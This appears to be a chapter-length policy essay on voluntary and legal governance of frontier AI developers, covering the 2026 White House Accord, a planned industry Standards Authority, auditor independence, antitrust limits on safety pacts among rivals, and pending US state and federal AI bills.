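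Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing risks. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities.

This is the same kind of arrangement as early Responsible Care. It can spread good practice, and members have their own reasons to act on a warning about an attack that might hit them next. But the Forum has no public procedure for inspecting members or punishing a company that does not disclose an embarrassing incident. If the chemical industry is a guide, the Forum should handle dangers that mainly threaten the developers better than those that mainly threaten everyone else.

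### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

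A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control under the Accord:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
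4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

Under the Accord, each company appoints its own team, auditor and board committee, and none of the four layers gives a rival any role. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but that description fits INPO better than the Accord. Together, the companies promise only to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

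The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

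These dates make the promises easier to check than most of those from 2023, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on the last day of December, receive the first report two years later and still meet the deadline for hiring. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could each write different ones, and the most careless could choose those that are easiest to meet.

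The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor therefore breaks no new rule. A company that falsely told customers it had met its commitments might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but it could avoid that by saying nothing or by openly leaving the Accord. The other risks are bad publicity and the displeasure of a president whose government is a large customer. His displeasure could hurt a company a good deal, but it depends on one person's opinion of the company and of AI risk, and two weeks before the signing Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax.

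### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious body, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release and get most of its money from the industry. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

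The companies originally wanted federal oversight for the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have since decided to go ahead without it and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

The change had to do with politics in Washington. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government acted further.

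According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some of the planners doubt it has the resources to do enough.

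The Authority could fill several gaps in the Accord by giving the six companies one standard in place of six and a list of auditors approved by someone other than the client. If it also wrote definitions precise enough to prove a breach, it would raise *p*.

FINRA works because the law makes membership compulsory and the SEC can overrule it when it protects its members. The plan for the Standards Authority so far includes neither, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The membership rules are also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

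| Body | What members share or would share | What happens to a member that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance, research and warnings about threats | No public penalty |
| White House Accord | Standards from regular meetings | Bad publicity and possibly the government's displeasure |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing standards, incident-reporting rules and certified auditors | Not yet decided |

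Unlike the signatories of the Accord, INPO's founders also agreed on the danger. Amodei has called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". A company that does not expect a rival's accident to hurt it has little reason to pay for inspections of that rival, and might even hope to win the rival's customers after an accident.

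### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Both the Accord and the Authority rely on auditors, and an auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured this effect in 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit.

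The researchers changed the rules for a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also took place where a government regulator received the reports and could act on them. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model will deceive its operators. Still, the basic conflict is the same. The Authority could collect a fee from every member, assign the auditors itself and repeat a sample of their tests. None of this needs a law if the members agree. Under the Accord, by contrast,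 each company hires its own auditor.

### Starting without the law

Critics think a private body will fail without legal backing. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Months earlier, when the White House was considering government oversight of testing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Chase Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). According to Stan, Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

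Responsible Care and the Nasdaq affair both support the critics. But "without legal backing" can mean without compulsory membership or without a public regulator watching the body. INPO managed without a law forcing utilities to join, but it had a regulator that could close plants. The planned Authority has no such regulator in the United States. The European Commission can fine frontier developers, but nothing so far connects its powers to the Authority's rules.

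Another complaint is that the body might protect its members from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. 李 reports similar fears that the Authority's standards could shut out competitors, especially those with open models. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying this, but the NASD's history shows that a self-regulatory body can protect a practice that costs outsiders money.

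Supporters answer that a private body can start work now. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, pointed to airlines as an industry whose companies help one another on safety. It also describes the odds of Congress passing an AI law before the end of the year as slim.

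Supporters of industry bodies are right that they can form quickly. The nuclear industry set up INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, and the six companies signed the Accord about two months after OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face. Lehane's airline example is weaker than it seems, because American airlines can't fly without a certificate from a federal regulator.

Supporters also expect legal force to come later, and the Accord itself allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Something similar happened to stockbrokers. The NASD began in 1939 with voluntary membership, and brokers joined partly because members gave one another better prices than they gave outsiders. Congress made membership practically compulsory in 1983. By then, brokers had spent decades working out the rules and training the inspectors, so Congress did not have to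 create either.

However, that took 44 years, and the SEC supervised the NASD from the start under a 1938 law. A process that slow would be of little use for AI, where the six developers in the earlier example had to detect a breach within months. A private body may also give politicians a reason to postpone the law it is supposed to prepare for. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

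The critics have better evidence on enforcement, while the supporters have better evidence on what a private body can usefully do in its first year or two. It can define what counts as an incident, agree on tests and train auditors, all of which a later law would need. To do more before Congress acts, it would have to make membership valuable in some other way, as the nuclear operators did through their insurer. The federal government could buy AI systems only from members in good standing. Insurers could require a certified audit before they cover a developer. Cloud companies could refuse to rent large clusters to a developer that the Authority had expelled. This would probably hurt the most, although several cloud companies compete with the developers they would be punishing.

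## Who has to agree, and whether the law lets them

If cloud companies refused to serve a developer that a standards body had expelled, they would be coercing it in Hardin's sense, but that alone would not give them the right to do so. Hardin recommended only coercion "mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He wrote this to reassure readers who associated coercion with distant and irresponsible bureaucrats.

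A pact among AI developers differs from Hardin's mutual coercion in two ways. First, a majority can bind the people it outvotes, as a town does when it taxes residents who opposed the tax, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Second, the people affected by AI systems far outnumber the companies that build them.

### Users and the people affected

Herdsmen who share a pasture bear the whole loss when it fails, so they take all of it into account when they vote. AI developers voting on safety testing may not, because accidents can also harm people who have no vote. Suppose thorough testing costs each of five developers $10 million a year. If they all skip it, each expects to lose an extra $5 million from accidents, and everyone else expects to lose $500 million in total. All five would vote to skip the tests because each would save $5 million overall, even though 95% of the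 expected harm would fall on others.

A pact on testing therefore does not meet Hardin's condition even when every developer signs it. It may still do good, since outsiders are safer if the five agree to test more than each would alone. But the companies that set the standard could also lower it without the consent of the people this would harm.

This objection is much weaker for a compute pool. If members decide who goes first in the queue, they are the ones who wait when the rule is bad. Hardin's test then requires only their agreement, as long as the rule affects no one else.

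| What the pact decides | Who bears the loss if it decides badly | Whose agreement Hardin's test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The order of jobs in a compute pool | Members | Members |
| Who may join the pool | Developers that the pool turns away, and their customers | Members and those outsiders |
| How often members may query a test set | Members, and anyone who relies on the scores | Members, plus regulators or buyers who use the scores |
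| How much testing a model needs before release | Mostly the public | The public, usually through a legislature |

### Why an agreement among rivals is suspect

Companies can profit from restraint even if it makes nobody safer. In the earlier example of six users, selfish users took 72 units in total, and an agreement cut this to 42. If the users are companies and the units are what they sell, the agreement raises the price from 12 to 42 and the companies' joint earnings from 864 to 1,764.

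Their customers lose more than the companies gain. The total amount by which customers value the units above the price falls from 2,592 to 882, a loss of 1,710. The companies gain 900, so the agreement leaves the two groups together 810 worse off. If each unit also harms outsiders by *h*, cutting 30 units prevents harm of 30*h*, so the agreement benefits society only if *h* exceeds 27.

But the companies gain 900 whatever *h* is, so their enthusiasm for an agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real, even when they sincerely believe it is.

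Antitrust law deals with this by treating such agreements as suspect from the start. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example.

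### What US law allows

Developers have the most freedom in joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later broadened, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the venture can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

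A joint project to improve ways of detecting deception in models should qualify, and so should a cluster that several companies share for that work. However, the Act does not protect terms that restrict what the partners research outside the venture, unless the venture needs those terms to stop members misusing one another's confidential information. Five developers could register a shared safety laboratory, but the registration would not protect a promise to slow down their own training.

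**Shared standards.** In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests, offer due process and appeals, and decide by consensus. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. A few leading developers that wrote a testing standard among themselves would probably not meet these conditions, so the planned Standards Authority may need to give smaller developers and outsiders a real part in its work.

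**Limits on output.** An agreement to pause development carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger.

Developers that each decide for themselves whether to pause have made no agreement and face little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

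Notices, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they are evidence of an agreement and its terms. OpenAI's 2026 pauses avoided this problem because OpenAI decided on them alone, which also meant they did not bind anyone else.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the transaction. The court would in effect be considering Hardin's "people affected", but developers can't count on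 such leniency.

A company acting alone may usually choose its customers, but a group of competitors has less freedom to refuse to deal with outsiders. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a case against the American Gas Association, which tested gas burners and gave approved models a seal. Radiant Burners, a manufacturer, alleged that the tests were unfair and influenced by its competitors, and that gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court let the case proceed and treated the alleged refusal as illegal *per se*.

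This is uncomfortably close to the proposal that cloud companies should refuse to serve developers without a certificate. Courts have since become more flexible. In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that courts should not automatically condemn an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something competitors must have. A small compute pool would probably pass this test, but an agreement among the largest cloud companies might not.

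### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

In his September essay proposing a slowdown, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

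The two men can both be right, because "safety work" covers several kinds of conduct. Existing law allows developers to admit evaluators, publish test methods and warn one another about attacks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Amodei's case is stronger when the safety work is an enforceable limit on how fast companies may advance.

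A federal agency cannot waive antitrust law, though. The Justice Department can say in a "business review letter" that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers and state attorneys general may still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It might fit a pact on dangerous AI, but the administration would have to support it.

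Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. The case relies almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

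The public statements are weaker evidence than this suggests. A developer can praise a rival's proposal without promising to follow it, and Amodei's only firm commitment in the essay, to admit evaluators, did not depend on anyone else. Chris Lehane's statement that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is better evidence for the subscribers. They would still need to show that this work included an agreement about pace and that the companies gave something up for it.

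Even a weak case can make lawyers cautious. Suppose a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $12. Their loss of $120 million would become $360 million after trebling, and each company could be liable for the whole amount.

The suit also shows that a slowdown affects people who did not agree to it. The public would be safer if it worked, but customers would wait longer for better products. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Antitrust law generally permits such requests, even from competitors acting together, because the government makes the decision.

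### The case against an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether rivals that slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned of "a long history" of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The same expert also objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, partly because of the engineers' case. At least one expert was open to an exemption.

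The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not say how many answered, so the result does not measure opinion in the profession. The arguments are still sound, though limited. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, and the timing is convenient because the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But guidance cannot stop a private suit like the subscribers'.

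*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is harsher and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". It would instead structure safety talks under current law until Washington provides better leadership. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a "broad exemption", which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

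The accusation about motives is hard to settle, because a company that feared disaster and one that wanted a cartel could both ask for an exemption. They would differ in the terms they wanted. A company worried only about safety should accept an exemption that expires after two years, lets officials attend the meetings, bans talk of prices and customers, and requires publication of every limit, while most of those terms would hinder a company that wanted a cartel.

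Wanting both regulation and an exemption is also less contradictory than Ferguson suggests, since an exemption could cover the months before a law takes effect. The request for an exemption becomes suspicious if the companies stop asking for the law once they have the exemption.

Others do want Congress to act. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption had become law by the time the subscribers sued.

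Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar prohibition, but also a general exception. An agreement may be lawful if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, though its view does not bind courts. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore slightly overstates the case in remarking that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. A safety pact might have a better chance under this exception than under US law, because AI users are among those an accident would harm.

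### Shutting out newcomers

A pool has to exclude someone, or it becomes open access. Ostrom's first principle for lasting commons is a clear boundary. But when the members are competitors, the boundary that protects the resource can also keep out new rivals.

The Supreme Court dealt with a physical version of this in 1912. A group of railways controlled the terminals and river crossings at St Louis, and no other railway could practically serve the city without using them. The Court left the shared system intact but required the group to admit any other railway on just and reasonable terms, and to let railways that did not join use the facilities on similar terms.

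The same approach would suit a compute pool that became essential. The pool could admit any developer that brings its share of chips, pays its share of the costs and accepts the same audits as other members. If the pool were full, it could require newcomers to supply extra capacity before using it. A rule that newcomers need the approval of their closest competitor would be harder to justify.

Members have even less reason to exclude anyone from a shared test set. An independent tester can score a newcomer's model without showing the newcomer any of the questions. The questions become less useful as more users are tested on them, but the tester can limit each user's queries and charge enough to write replacements.

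A rule can also exclude companies without mentioning them. Requiring every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because they can build dangerous models too. A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, and a common fund could pay for small developers' tests.

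Hardin answered complaints about fairness by writing that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." He was defending private property, which he admitted was unjust because, for example, a fool can inherit a fortune. He also complained that people reject reforms for any flaw but never hold the existing arrangement to the same standard. This is a fair point in favour of an imperfect pact, because the alternative is the race that would happen without it, not an ideal law that nobody has passed.

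But the remark justifies an injustice only if it prevents ruin and nothing fairer would. Neither condition holds for a closed compute pool, since crowding causes delays rather than ruin and the members could admit newcomers on fair terms. Ruin is a more serious possibility if developers neglect testing, but even then the remark supports holding a newcomer to the same tests as everyone else, not barring it from the market. It also matters that the companies warning of ruin are the ones that benefit from the injustice.

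### Companies outside the Accord

The companies that did not sign the White House Accord include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The missing companies matter for different reasons. Amazon and Microsoft rent out much of the compute that other developers use, so a pact that relied on cloud companies for enforcement would need them. A Chinese developer may release a model's weights for anyone to download, and safeguards agreed in Washington do not apply to the copies. A smaller developer may pose little danger now but could catch up while the signatories hold back.

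So far the Accord contains little that would slow its signatories, so outsiders gain little by staying out. A real limit on pace would give them more to gain. In the earlier example with six equal users, a single outsider earned five times as much as each member. The members could put pressure on the outsider by refusing to supply or certify it, but that is the step competition law is most likely to block. Members of a pact on pace therefore need the state's help against outsiders, even if they all keep their promises.

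### Who watches the watchers

Hardin worried that the administrators who ran his system would be especially prone to corruption. Legislatures would have to leave the details to them because statutes cannot spell out every case. He quoted the Latin question *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("Who shall watch the watchers themselves?"). He answered that society must invent "corrective feedbacks" to keep administrators honest, but he did not say what these might be.

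Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this worry about the evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with an interest in the company's success. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

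METR's first reviews of Anthropic count somewhat against this prediction, because METR publicly disagreed with the company about a warning threshold. But the disagreement did not threaten a release or a large contract. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

Officials at a public regulator may hope for industry jobs, and a president may press them to approve a friendly company's model or delay a critic's. Fairly ordinary measures could supply the feedback that Hardin thought was missing to keep regulators honest: published reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to the courts, a two-year ban on officials joining a developer after they leave, and outside researchers who repeat some of the tests. It also helps if a second government can enforce the rule, because one captured agency then cannot cancel it.

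### Agreement by statute

A statute comes closer to Hardin's phrase than a pact does. Voters elect the legislature, so people who will never build an AI model have a say, and the majority's decision binds companies that opposed it. A statute also removes most of the antitrust problem. Felstead notes that a developer that stops because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious federal proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

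| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | A discussion draft with support from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires a licence before a developer releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive of the three |

All three would make American voters a party to the agreement through Congress, and state legislatures would remain parties because they could demand more of developers. Developers would have to comply even if they had signed nothing. MONITOR would go furthest, because the public's representative would have to consent explicitly to each advanced model before its release. This requirement would give the people affected the strongest protection, but it would also give officials the most power to misuse.

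Passing any of them will be difficult. Jacobs and her colleagues released their outline only on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

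California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

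Under SB 53, each company writes most of its own safety framework, and the public makes it binding through law. This solves part of the problem with voluntary commitments, because a company can no longer ignore its published framework without legal risk. But the public has little say over how demanding the framework is, and a $1 million penalty would not deter a company that could gain billions.

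The same law gives more people a say over compute. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state provides the money. The consortium's 14 seats are for academics, labour unions, public-interest groups and technical experts. Prospective users of the cluster therefore share the planning with people AI affects in other ways, which is closer to Hardin's test than a pool run by five developers.

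People in other countries remain outside all these agreements. An AI system released in California could harm someone in Kenya, who cannot vote in California or US federal elections. Kenya could pass a law to keep the product off its market, but it would need an agreement with the United States to inspect the data centre where the developer trained the model.
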